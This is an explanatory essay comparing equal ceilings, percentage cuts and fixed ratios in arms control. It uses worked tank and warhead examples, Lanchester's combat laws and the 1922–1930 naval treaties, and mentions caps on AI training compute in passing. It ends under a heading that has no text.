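# Equal versus proportionate limits in arms-control agreements between parties of unequal size

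## Equal and proportionate limits: the basic choices

States that agree to limit their weapons must decide whether to set the same limit for every party or base each party's limit on something like its existing forces, its population or the length of its borders. The choice hardly matters unless the parties differ in size, in which case it determines who gives up what, who is safer afterwards, and which government can defend the result at home as fair. The United States and Russia accepted identical ceilings in New START, a nuclear treaty that ran until February 2026, while the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 held American, British and Japanese battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. The same choice arises in proposals to cap the computing power that countries use to train AI, of which the United States has far more than China.

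### What arms control is for

Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, defines arms control as any agreement by which states regulate part of their military capability. The agreement may cover the number, type, location or readiness of weapons. Arms control differs from disarmament, which aims to get rid of weapons altogether.

The usual list of arms control's aims goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They argued that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Michael Krepon reprints the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) and calls it the most widely used definition in the field. Most analysts put the prevention of war first, according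 to Larsen. The aims can conflict. In *The Foundations of Arms Control*, Daase and Kuhn (2025) give the example of spending on communications and redeployments that reduce false alarms, which makes war less likely but preparation for it more expensive.

These aims do not require the parties to end up equal. Whether they should depends partly on what someone thinks causes wars, and Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, classifies views of arms control on that basis. People who blame the arms industry and its allies want disarmament. People who blame weapons that make it advantageous to strike first want stability, and could presumably accept unequal numbers as long as neither side gains by attacking. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning limits that keep the more peaceful side ahead.

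A confidence-building measure makes military activity more predictable without necessarily cutting forces. It requires parties to notify each other of military activities, let others observe them, keep forces apart or refrain from certain actions. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, announce them and let others observe. The United States and the Soviet Union had set up their crisis hotline in 1963, before the term existed. *Military confidence building measures*, a catalogue from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists many such measures, from calendars of exercises to buffer zones and limits on troop movements.

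### Five rules for two unequal armies

Suppose country A has 1,000 tanks and country B has 400. A leads by 600 tanks, or by 2.5 to 1.

Under an *equal numerical cut*, each party gives up the same number of weapons. If A and B each scrap 100 tanks, A has 900 left and B has 300. The gap is still 600 tanks, but the ratio has risen from 2.5 to 3. Any equal cut between unequal parties raises the ratio, because (A − c)/(B − c) is larger than A/B whenever A is larger than B and the cut, c, is smaller than B. If each party scraps 400 tanks, B has none and A still has 600.

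Under an *equal percentage cut*, every party gives up the same share of what it holds. At 25 per cent, A scraps 250 tanks and B scraps 100, which leaves them with 750 and 300. The ratio stays at 2.5 and the gap narrows to 450. The result depends heavily on the baseline, the declared or agreed holdings from which the parties calculate their cuts. If B declares 500 tanks when it has 400, a 25 per cent cut lets it keep 375, so it scraps 25 real tanks instead of 100.

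An *equal ceiling* is the same maximum for every party, regardless of how much each held before. New START set equal ceilings, which Daase and Kuhn list as 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers for each country. In the tank example, a ceiling of 300 produces parity, which means equality on a stated measure, here the number of tanks. A must give up 700 tanks and B 100. At any ceiling of 400 or less, A gives up 600 more tanks than B if both keep as many as they are allowed. The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* found the same pattern in a plan for equal limits on NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. NATO needed to make only small reductions because the Pact had far more weapons in the region.

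A ceiling can also fall between the two starting points. With a ceiling of 600 tanks, A scraps 400 and B may build another 200. That would still count as arms control, since Larsen, like Daase and Kuhn, allows for agreements that increase some weapons where the increase makes the balance more stable.

Under a *fixed ratio*, the parties agree on a proportion and set maximums to match. If A and B settle on 5 to 3, A might keep 500 tanks and B 300. The ratio can match existing strength, which has the same result as an equal percentage cut, or it can be a bargain between existing strength and parity, as in this example.

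*Limits set by need* depend on a task or a circumstance. Suppose A has 2,000 kilometres of land border, B has 1,000, and the treaty allows three tanks for every ten kilometres. A may keep 600 tanks and B 300. Border length is the yardstick here, meaning the quantity to which the limit is scaled, and the parties have good reason to argue about which yardstick to use. If the yardstick is population and A has five times as many people as B, a limit of 300 tanks for B would allow A 1,500, more than it has.

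Fixed ratios and limits set by need are both proportionate limits, since each party's maximum follows some feature of that party.

| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A gives up | B gives up | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 2.5 |
| Equal numerical cut of 100 | 900 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 600 | 3.0 |
| Equal percentage cut of 25 per cent | 750 | 300 | 250 | 100 | 450 | 2.5 |
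| Limit by border length | 600 | 300 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 2.0 |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3 | 500 | 300 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 1.7 |
| Equal ceiling of 300 | 300 | 300 | 700 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, B gives up 100 tanks and keeps 300 under every rule. The dispute is only over how many tanks A keeps, which ranges from 300 to 900 depending on the rule.

### Equal in what?

Each rule is equal on one measure and unequal on another, so calling an agreement "symmetric" is meaningful only if the measure is specified. The equal numerical cut requires both parties to scrap the same number of tanks, but B loses a quarter of its force and A only a tenth. The equal percentage cut takes the same share from each, but A scraps two and a half times as many tanks as B. The equal ceiling leaves both with the same number of tanks, but A gives up 70 per cent of its tanks and B 25 per cent. The border rule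 allows each party the same number of tanks per kilometre. A 5 to 3 ratio is equal only on whatever measure the parties used to justify it, perhaps industrial output.

Philosophers and economists know this problem from arguments about equality between people. The economist Sen (1979) used the question as the title of a lecture, *Equality of What?* *Freer than Others*, a London Review of Books review of Sen's later work, explains that equal food rations meet people's needs unequally because people differ in weight, age and health.

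Arsenals are also hard to compare because they rarely contain the same weapons. RAND's *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion*, a study for the American-Soviet talks in Geneva, compared ways of measuring missile forces, including throw-weight, the load a missile can carry towards its target. The two countries' missile forces started out closer by a weighted measure than by throw-weight alone, so RAND thought the weighted measure offered better prospects of a compromise.

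Another approach is to let each side value its own weapons. Peace Magazine's *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries* describes Salter's scheme, in which each superpower lists its nuclear weapons and divides 100 per cent of "military value" among them as it sees fit. The bargain works like two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses, so an owner who undervalues a weapon risks losing it for little credit. This seems to remove the need for a common measure of military value. But if both sides give up the same percentage, a party that starts well ahead will probably finish well ahead.

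In 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on cutting their troops in Central Europe. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, sets out the two positions. The Pact wanted each side to cut about 17 per cent, while NATO wanted an equal ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. By Western estimates, the Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area and NATO had 777,000. On those figures, the ceiling would have required the Pact to cut 225,000 troops and NATO 77,000. The percentage cut would have left the Pact with about 768,000 and NATO with about 645,000, preserving the Pact's relative lead.

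The East answered that the two sides were already level and that the West was seeking a military advantage. In 1976 it presented its own count of 805,000 Pact ground troops, which meant that the ceiling would have required it to cut 105,000. In 1978 the East accepted the ceiling in principle, provided that the West accepted Eastern figures for Pact forces, which the West thought were wrong. The two sides were now disputing the baseline rather than the rule. The talks lasted 16 years by Daase and Kuhn's count and never produced an agreement.

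### Computing power as something to limit

The same rules work for any quantity that the parties can count, and some people want to apply them to the computing power used for AI. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to fit its data. Each operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total is the model's training compute. AI chips are processors that perform very many of these operations at once. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would complete about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days of continuous use. The case for a cap is that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so a limit might slow the arrival of dangerous abilities or ease a race between countries. Chips are also easier to count than ideas or code because they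 are physical objects, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. A training-run cap would limit the compute used to train any single model, while a compute stock cap would be more like a limit on tanks, because it would set a maximum for all the AI chips or processing power in a country.

### Military purpose and equity purpose

A term in an agreement can serve a military purpose, an equity purpose, or both. It serves a military purpose if it affects the likelihood of an attack, the losses an attack would bring, or its outcome. It serves an equity purpose if it shows that the parties are equals or are treated fairly, whatever its military effect.

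Suppose a river separates A from B, and A has 60 vehicles that can lay a bridge strong enough for tanks. A agrees to store them 400 kilometres from the river. B has no such vehicles and promises nothing. The agreement does not display equality, since it binds only A. But it makes a surprise attack by A much harder, because A would need days to bring the vehicles forward and B could watch them coming.

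Suppose A and B agree to inspect each other's tank depots four times a year. Both already count the other's tanks by satellite, so the inspectors learn nothing new, and ending the visits would not make an attack more likely or easier. B, the smaller country, may still want the visits because its officers can inspect A's bases on the same terms as A's officers inspect B's, and its government can cite this equal treatment in parliament.

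A term's wording is a poor guide to its effect. Maurer notes that a state seeking an advantage can propose a symmetrical limit on a technology that helps its adversary more. A ban on anti-tank missiles would apply to both A and B, but it would deprive B of a cheap defence against A's larger tank force. A duty to announce every exercise with more than 500 tanks would also apply to both, but B has only 400 tanks and would never have to announce one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal because it recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids everyone else to join them. Daase and Kuhn explain the military reasoning that fewer nuclear states mean less risk of a regional conflict growing into a nuclear war. They add that some people call the asymmetry an injustice.

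Real negotiators usually want several things at once. *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategic Arms Control* (Dunn, Baklitskiy and Zhao, 2021) gives several reasons for pursuing nuclear agreements, including removing the fear of a surprise first strike, better relations between adversaries and solidarity within alliances. The United Nations General Assembly has asked that confidence-building measures respect "undiminished security at the lowest level of armaments", a standard that does not mention equal numbers. By that standard, B needs a military argument for demanding an equal ceiling of 300 tanks. It has one if 300 tanks cannot reliably hold off the 750 that A would keep after a 25 per cent cut. Otherwise, the equal ceiling adds more to B's standing than to its safety.

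## How a ratio of forces translates into security

Whether country B's 300 tanks could hold off 750 depends on the kind of fighting. In some kinds, a 2.5-to-1 lead in numbers gives much more than two and a half times the strength, and in others it gives less.

### Lanchester's square law

The best-known attempt to answer the question mathematically comes from a British engineer, Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*. Suppose that two fleets of identical ships, A in one and B in the other, fire at each other, and that every ship still afloat destroys a small fraction, k, of an enemy ship each minute. The first fleet loses kB ships a minute and the second loses kA:

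dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

When A falls by a small amount, A² falls by about 2A times that amount, so A² falls by 2A × kB a minute. Likewise, B² falls by 2B × kA a minute. These rates are equal, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. If the first fleet starts larger, the second reaches zero first, and the first has √(A² − B²) ships left, where A and B are the starting numbers.

Under the square law, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. The larger fleet benefits twice, because it has more guns and because the enemy has to spread its fire over more ships. At the start of a battle between 10 ships and 7, the smaller fleet loses 10 ships for every 7 it sinks. According to Lawrence's *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios* (2009), the US Army's 1958 manual *Maneuver Control* used the same proportion, so an advancing force with a superiority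 of 5 to 1 would suffer about a fifth of the enemy's losses.

Now suppose the fleet of 10 has to cross an ocean to fight, and submarines, breakdowns and the need to guard its supply line reduce it by 30 per cent on the way, so that it arrives with 7 ships.

| Attacker | Defender | Strengths compared | Ships left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 100 to 49 | 7.1 attackers |
| 10 | 6 | 100 to 36 | 8.0 attackers |
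| 7, after the crossing | 7 | 49 to 49 | None on either side |
| 7, after the crossing | 6 | 49 to 36 | 3.6 attackers |

Without the crossing, a defender loses badly with either 6 or 7 ships. After it, a defender with 7 ships fights to a draw, but one with 6 loses its whole fleet while the attacker keeps half of the ships that arrived. A defender could therefore reasonably regard 7 as enough and 6 as too few. In 1921 Japan's navy demanded 70 per cent of American strength but got 60 per cent.

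The argument works only if the crossing reduces the number of ships. If all 10 arrive but each fights only 70 per cent as well, the attacker's strength is 0.7 × 100 = 70, and the defender needs 8.4 ships to match it.

Under the square law, the winner's surviving share depends only on the starting ratio, so an equal percentage cut does not change the predicted outcome of a war. If A's 1,000 tanks fought B's 400, A would finish with 92 per cent of its force, and the same is true after a 25 per cent cut to 750 against 300. An equal numerical cut makes B's position worse. If each side gave up 100 tanks, leaving 900 against 300, A would finish with 94 per cent.

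### How well the law describes real battles

Lanchester expected the law to hold only where every weapon is within range and aimed at a particular target. He thought naval battles came close to this, since gunners always aim at a particular ship and ships cannot take cover. If troops instead fire into an area where they know the enemy to be, a larger enemy force also offers more targets, so strength grows only in proportion to numbers. Strength is also proportional to numbers in hand-to-hand fighting, where a man can usually fight only one opponent at a time. Under this linear law, 10 against 7 leaves 3 survivors instead of 7.1.

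The historical record gives the square law limited support. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports a reanalysis of the battle of Iwo Jima in which the square law accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the data. But a logarithmic version accounted for 94 per cent and the linear law for 90, so the battle is weak evidence for choosing one law over the others. Researchers who compared the basic laws with daily casualties from the 1943 tank battle of Kursk found that none of them worked.

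Air combat should suit Lanchester's square law, as he expected. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted equations to the daily losses of both air forces. British losses rose with the number of German sorties, as the law predicts. In the best fit, German losses also depended on the number of German sorties, although the law predicts that they should rise with the number of British sorties. Horwood, MacKay and Price, in *Air Power Review*, looked at several air campaigns and found no consistent square law, but they did find a difference between attacking and defending.

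MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, suggests one reason for the poor fits. The law describes continuous fighting with everyone engaged, and nobody keeps good daily records in those conditions, so the good records that exist probably describe several smaller fights. MacKay also cites an analysis of many battles, in which the best-fitting equations imply that strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7. On that estimate, doubling a force raises its strength by only about 60 per cent.

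The ocean-crossing argument still partly holds, because seven identical ships match seven under any of these laws. But the choice of law affects how badly a defender with six ships loses, since the attacker would have 1 ship left under the linear law instead of 3.6.

### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers have long used the simpler rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. They reason that defenders can prepare positions, hide and choose their ground, while attackers have to move in the open. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, translates the rule into Lanchester's terms. For 3 attackers to evenly match 1 defender under the square law, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker.

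The rule mattered politically in the 1980s, when analysts disagreed about whether NATO could stop a Soviet attack. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts the argument. The political scientist John Mearsheimer used the rule to assess the balance in Europe. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, challenged it using historical data collected by Trevor Dupuy. Mearsheimer questioned the data, Dupuy defended them, and the journal *International Security* then closed the exchange.

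The US Army's manual FM 6-0 gives defenders a 50 per cent chance of winning when outnumbered three to one, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019). A companion article (2019) uses the institute's database of division-level battles to compare this estimate with 672 engagements fought between 1904 and 1991.

| Attackers per defender | Attacker won | Engagements |
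|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% | 77 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% | 150 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% | 123 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% | 56 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% | 53 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% | 48 |

Attackers with only slightly larger forces won more than half the time, so the Army's version looks wrong. The drop from 83 to 69 per cent is odd, and it remains when the Dupuy Institute excludes attacks that were only probes. With about 50 engagements in each band, the drop may be chance.

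These figures cover only attacks that commanders chose to make, so they do not show that any army with a small lead has a 55 per cent chance of winning. A commander who attacks at 1.2 to 1 probably has some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops. Troop quality certainly mattered on the Eastern Front in the Second World War. The Dupuy Institute found that, at odds of two to one or better, German attacks succeeded while Soviet attacks succeeded only 56 per cent of the time. The figures also leave out attacks that commanders decided were not worth making, and many defenders may have been safe for that reason.

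Even where the three-to-one rule is true, it applies to a stretch of front, not a whole war. Suppose A and B each keep 300 tanks under an equal ceiling, and B spreads its tanks evenly over ten stretches of border, 30 on each. A leaves 15 tanks on each of eight stretches and masses 90 on each of the other two. A then outnumbers B three to one where it wants to attack, although the totals are equal.

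The outcome depends on how much the ground favors the defender. If B's tanks are dug in and the three-to-one rule holds, the forces on the two main stretches would destroy each other, and A would lose 180 tanks to destroy 60. If the fighting is in open country and the defender has no advantage, then under the square law A would lose about 10 tanks and B would again lose 60. A would then have about 170 tanks to send through two gaps in B's border.

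Davis works through a fuller version with reserves and holding attacks. If the three-to-one rule holds in each sector, the break-even ratio for the whole theatre is typically about 1.5 to 1, and between 1.2 and 2.1 in Davis's cases. In mobile warfare with no defender's advantage, the ratio falls to about 0.8 or 0.9, so a party with slightly fewer forces could attack on favourable terms. Davis notes that estimates of the Warsaw Pact's lead over NATO in the mid-to-late 1980s ranged from 1.5:1 to 2.2:1, close enough to break-even to explain why the argument was so bitter.

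An equal ceiling therefore protects both parties where defence has the advantage. Where attack has the advantage, it may protect neither, and could give each side a reason to move first. The calculation also gives B a reasonable military case against the 25 per cent cut. A ratio of 2.5 to 1 is below the three-to-one rule, but it is above every theatre ratio in Davis's range, and attackers won 83 per cent of the recorded engagements at ratios between 2.50 and 2.99 to 1.

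### Why equal totals can leave unequal security

The crossing loss falls on whichever party has to travel. If two countries have 10 ships each and the loss is 30 percent, the country that must fight near the other's coast brings 7 ships against 10. A government that has promised to defend a distant ally may have to accept this loss, while a government that only wants to defend its own coast does not.

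A country with two fronts is in a similar position. If it has 10 ships and must keep 5 on each coast, an enemy with 10 can attack one coast and then the other. Under the square law, the enemy would have 8.7 ships left after the first battle and 7.1 after the second. To match the enemy, the divided fleet would need about 14 ships, or 40 per cent more than the enemy has, which is the figure Lanchester gives. Lanchester adds that even this may be too few, because the enemy could go home for repairs between battles.

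Slow mobilisation divides a force in time, with the same result. Suppose A and B each have 300 tanks, but B has full-time crews for only 150 and needs two weeks to call up reservists for the rest. If A attacks at once and beats each half in turn, it finishes with 212 tanks. A ceiling on tanks would not account for this difference. Warning matters for the same reason. Davis argues that NATO's position in a war would have depended critically on how it responded to signs of an attack. A defender with time to move its reserves to the threatened sectors raises the ratio the attacker needs.

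Allies can make equal national totals misleading, but an ally's value depends on when it arrives. In one of Lanchester's examples, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that it fights one after the other, since 50² = 40² + 30². If the two armies combine first, they have nearly twice its fighting strength (70² = 4,900 against 50² = 2,500).

Better weapons can also give one side an advantage when numbers are equal, although under the square law they only weakly offset smaller numbers. Fighting strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so a force with half as many units needs four times the quality to match its opponent. In MacKay's example, a force outnumbered two to one loses even though its units are three times as effective. Lanchester explains this with a machine-gunner who fires as effectively as 16 riflemen but is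 worth only four of them. The enemy aims at the gunner the fire it would have spread over four riflemen, so the gunner lasts a quarter as long.

This discount on quality can disappear. MacKay points out that a small, technically superior force may find targets everywhere while its enemy cannot make use of its greater numbers, and quality then counts for much more. Two countries with 300 tanks each could therefore differ greatly in strength, and negotiators would find it hard to agree on how much.

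### Three parties that each want to match the other two

Parity is at least possible between two parties. If there are three, each may worry that the other two will combine, and so want a force as large as both of theirs together, but they cannot all have one.

Three parties have forces a, b and c, all greater than zero. The first party demands a ≥ b + c and the second demands b ≥ a + c. Adding the two gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, which can be true only if c is zero or less. Since c is greater than zero, no set of forces can satisfy even two of the parties, let alone all three. This holds however many weapons each party has, so neither cuts nor increases solve the problem.

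The same contradiction arises if each party plans to fight the other two one after the other. Under the square law, the demands become a² ≥ b² + c² and b² ≥ a² + c², and adding them gives 0 ≥ 2c², which is impossible when c is positive.

If three parties have forces a, b and c, and each wants at least a fraction s of the other two's combined forces, adding the three requirements gives a + b + c ≥ 2s(a + b + c), so s can be at most one half. Equal ceilings reach that maximum. With 300 tanks each, every party could face 600 if the other two combined, a ratio of two to one. That is tolerable if an attacker needs an overall advantage of three to one, but dangerous if it needs only 1.5 to one.

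India faces this difficulty because both China and Pakistan are its rivals. American nuclear planners face it because they want to deter both Russia and China, whose arsenal is smaller but growing. The difficulty eases if two of the parties are firm allies who do not fear each other, because forces of 600, 300 and 300 then give the two sides parity. The Vienna talks treated NATO and the Warsaw Pact as two sides in this way.

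### Nuclear weapons and the number that survive

Lanchester's law describes forces that try to destroy each other. A nuclear-armed country, by contrast, can deter an attack without being able to win an exchange of fire, if enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. The number of surviving weapons can therefore matter more than the ratio of forces.

Suppose country P has 2,000 warheads and country Q has 400, each on its own missile in its own silo. P aims two warheads at every silo, and each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target. A silo's chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so about 64 of Q's warheads survive. P has used 800 warheads and has 1,200 left. Q is still secure if the threat of 50 warheads landing on P's cities is enough to deter P, even though 64 tanks would have no hope against 1,200 in a battle.

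Now both countries cut their warheads by 50 per cent. P has 1,000 and Q has 200, so the ratio is still 5 to 1. P again aims two warheads at every silo, using 400, and about 32 of Q's warheads survive, fewer than the 50 Q needs for deterrence. With these numbers, Q could not safely accept a cut of 22 per cent or more.

The ratio still matters somewhat because it determines how many warheads P can aim at each silo. Under an equal ceiling of 400, Q would give up nothing. P could aim only one warhead at each silo, so 160 of Q's warheads would survive an attack that used P's whole arsenal. In this case, an equal ceiling has a clear military benefit for the smaller party.

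Q could also protect itself without changing the totals. If it kept 60 of its 400 warheads on submarines that P could not find, it could halve its arsenal by scrapping only missiles in silos. All 60 at sea would survive an attack, along with about 22 of the 140 left in silos. These 82 would be enough. But if P also had missile defences that could shoot down 40 of them, only 42 would land, and Q would again have too few.

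## Ratios based on existing strength: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In November 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to negotiate limits on their navies. The United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships they could not easily afford. The talks concentrated on capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time.

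### Which ships count as existing strength

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference with a detailed plan for the three largest navies. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the printed text of the opening speeches, sets out its principles. All three countries would abandon their programmes for new capital ships, build none for at least ten years, and scrap some older ones. The limits would take account of existing strength. The plan would measure each navy's strength by its capital-ship tonnage, a measure of the ships' weight, and allow smaller warships in proportion.

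By Hughes's figures, the United States would scrap about 846,000 tons, Britain 583,000 and Japan 449,000, counting unfinished ships at their full size. The American share included 15 new ships, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. The Spectator (1921) reported the resulting limits as 500,000 tons each for the American and British fleets and about 300,000 for Japan's.

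Estimates of existing strength depended on which ships counted. Hughes gave credit for unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, so a half-finished ship counted as half a ship, according to a press cable in the National Library of New Zealand's newspaper archive. This helped the United States, which had the most tonnage under construction. Japan's delegation counted differently and initially put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5, whereas Hughes proposed 100:100:60, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

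Japan's count would have given its navy the 70 per cent of American strength that it wanted. But it would also have put Britain almost 50 per cent ahead of the United States, which no American government would have accepted. Britain settled for parity because it expected to finish third if the building race went on. The ratio therefore reflected what each country could build as well as what it already had.

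A dispute over Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* nearly upset the ratio. Hughes's plan listed the ship for scrapping as unfinished, but Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, replied that it had already steamed 500 miles under its own power and had just entered service. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older ship, while the United States could finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones. A cable in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported that Britain agreed on condition that the ratio stayed the same. The negotiators therefore raised all three maximums by 5 per cent.

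The final treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

| Country | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Share of US limit | Aircraft-carrier limit (tons) | Share of US limit | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% | 22 |
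| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 | 60% | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% | 10 |

People usually quote the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the French and Italian limits work out to 1.67. The limits applied to replacement ships, so a navy could stay above its maximum until it retired its older ships. For example, Britain began with 580,450 tons and France with 221,170.

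Italy had the smallest fleet of the five but won the same limit as France. It never built enough ships to match the French, but its government counted the equal limit as a great success because it valued parity mainly for the prestige.

### The fortification freeze that made 60 per cent acceptable

Japan's navy thought it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, for the reasons shown in the ocean-crossing example. The American navy had reached a similar estimate, as 1914-1918-online notes, so the American delegation wanted to limit Japan to 60 per cent.

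Kato, an admiral and the navy minister, accepted 60 per cent over his naval advisers' protests because he thought Japan needed sound finances and good relations with the United States. But he had to defend the figure at home. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the record of a 1936 meeting of American officials, quotes the minutes of Kato's talks with Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour. Kato asked how he could justify 60 per cent to the Japanese people. He then suggested that it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would do the same on Formosa (now Taiwan) and some smaller islands.

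Hughes accepted a freeze only as part of a package that included the naval ratio and a treaty in which the United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect one another's Pacific possessions. Negotiators removed Hawaii from the freeze and added the Kurile, Bonin and Ryukyu islands to Japan's list. Britain's obligations covered Hong Kong and British islands east of the 110th meridian, except those near Canada and those belonging to Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain remained free to build a base there.

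All three powers promised not to build new bases or enlarge existing ones in the listed places, but the freeze affected them unequally. Japan's main bases were on its home islands, which the freeze did not cover. The United States could not develop a major base west of Hawaii, which is more than 6,000 kilometres from Japan. An American fleet would reach Japanese waters short of fuel, with nowhere nearby to repair damage.

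The freeze therefore adjusted the numerical ratio for geography. If the lack of bases raised the American fleet's losses in crossing the Pacific from 30 to 40 per cent, Japan could meet it on equal terms with 60 per cent of American strength instead of 70. The negotiators could not measure the real loss in advance, so they could not know whether the freeze offset exactly ten percentage points. But it clearly helped Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

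The concession may have been smaller than it appeared, because the United States had shown little sign of using the option it gave up. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, an American general called the Philippines indefensible, and an admiral pointed out that the United States had held them for 38 years without fortifying them properly. The freeze explains 14 of those years, but the United States had been free to build during the other 24.

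The freeze and the ratio with Japan depended on each other. In *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*, his instructions for the 1935 naval conference, Hull agreed to continue the freeze in any treaty that preserved the ratio. After Japan left the conference, Britain suggested renewing the freeze by itself. American officials saw no reason to keep this concession after Japan had abandoned the ratio they received in return.

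### Geneva, London and the cruiser yardstick

Hughes had proposed the same 5:5:3 ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the Washington treaty did not limit their total tonnage. It only limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies soon treated that maximum as the standard design and began to compete in large cruisers instead of battleships.

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference in Geneva in 1927 to extend the ratio to these ships. France and Italy declined to take part. Britain and the United States accepted parity in principle but disagreed on what it meant. The Americans proposed a modest total tonnage and wanted to use much of it for large cruisers with 8-inch guns, because they had few overseas bases and needed long-range ships. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them smaller ships with 6-inch guns, because it had to patrol trade routes across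 the world.

Each proposal favoured the country that made it. A single low total would have left Britain short of ships for its trade routes. A restriction to smaller guns would have suited Britain because the Washington treaty allowed countries to strengthen merchant ships' decks for 6-inch guns, and Britain had the largest merchant fleet. Britain wanted a limit based on need, while the United States wanted equal tonnage. The conference failed after six weeks. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, dates the low point in Anglo-American relations to that failure and its aftermath.

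In 1929 the new American president, Herbert Hoover, tried to find a yardstick for comparing different types of cruisers. It would start with a ship's tonnage and reduce that figure if the ship was old or had smaller guns. Two fleets could then have the same total value even if one had more ships and the other had larger ones. The difficulty was deciding how much to subtract. The larger the discount for 6-inch guns, the more light cruisers Britain could have. No treaty adopted a general formula, but the attempt helped the American and British governments reduce their disagreement to a few ships.

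The London Naval Treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into heavy ones, with guns larger than 6.1 inches, and light ones. It allowed Britain more total cruiser tonnage but the United States more heavy cruisers.

| Class | United States (tons) | British Empire (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of US limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
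| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

One clause kept an exchange rate for cruisers by allowing the United States to replace each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. Applied to the whole cruiser force, this rate makes the American allowance worth about 274,600 tons of heavy cruisers and the British allowance about 273,500. The two were therefore almost exactly equal, although Britain's allowance was 15,500 tons larger before conversion. Japan's allowance was worth 64 per cent of the American one.

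Time reported that Japan's chief delegate at London, Wakatsuki Reijiro, sought 70 per cent of American strength overall. Japan also wanted 70 per cent in heavy cruisers. It missed the overall figure by a quarter of a percentage point. The treaty allowed it only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, but the Americans promised to delay their last three ships. With 15 American ships in service instead of 18, Japan would have 72 per cent until about the end of the treaty.

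The equal limit of 52,700 tons on submarines raised Japan's relative standing but forced it to cut submarines that its war plan relied on. The Japanese navy had asked for a fixed 78,000 tons, whatever the other countries had, because it wanted submarines to weaken an American fleet as it crossed the ocean.

Battleship numbers fell too, to 15 each for the United States and Britain and 9 for Japan, which preserved the 5:5:3 ratio. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text from NavWeaps) extended the pause in building replacement battleships through 1936. France and Italy did not join the cruiser limits, mainly because Italy insisted on parity with France and France refused.

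### Japan asks for a common upper limit

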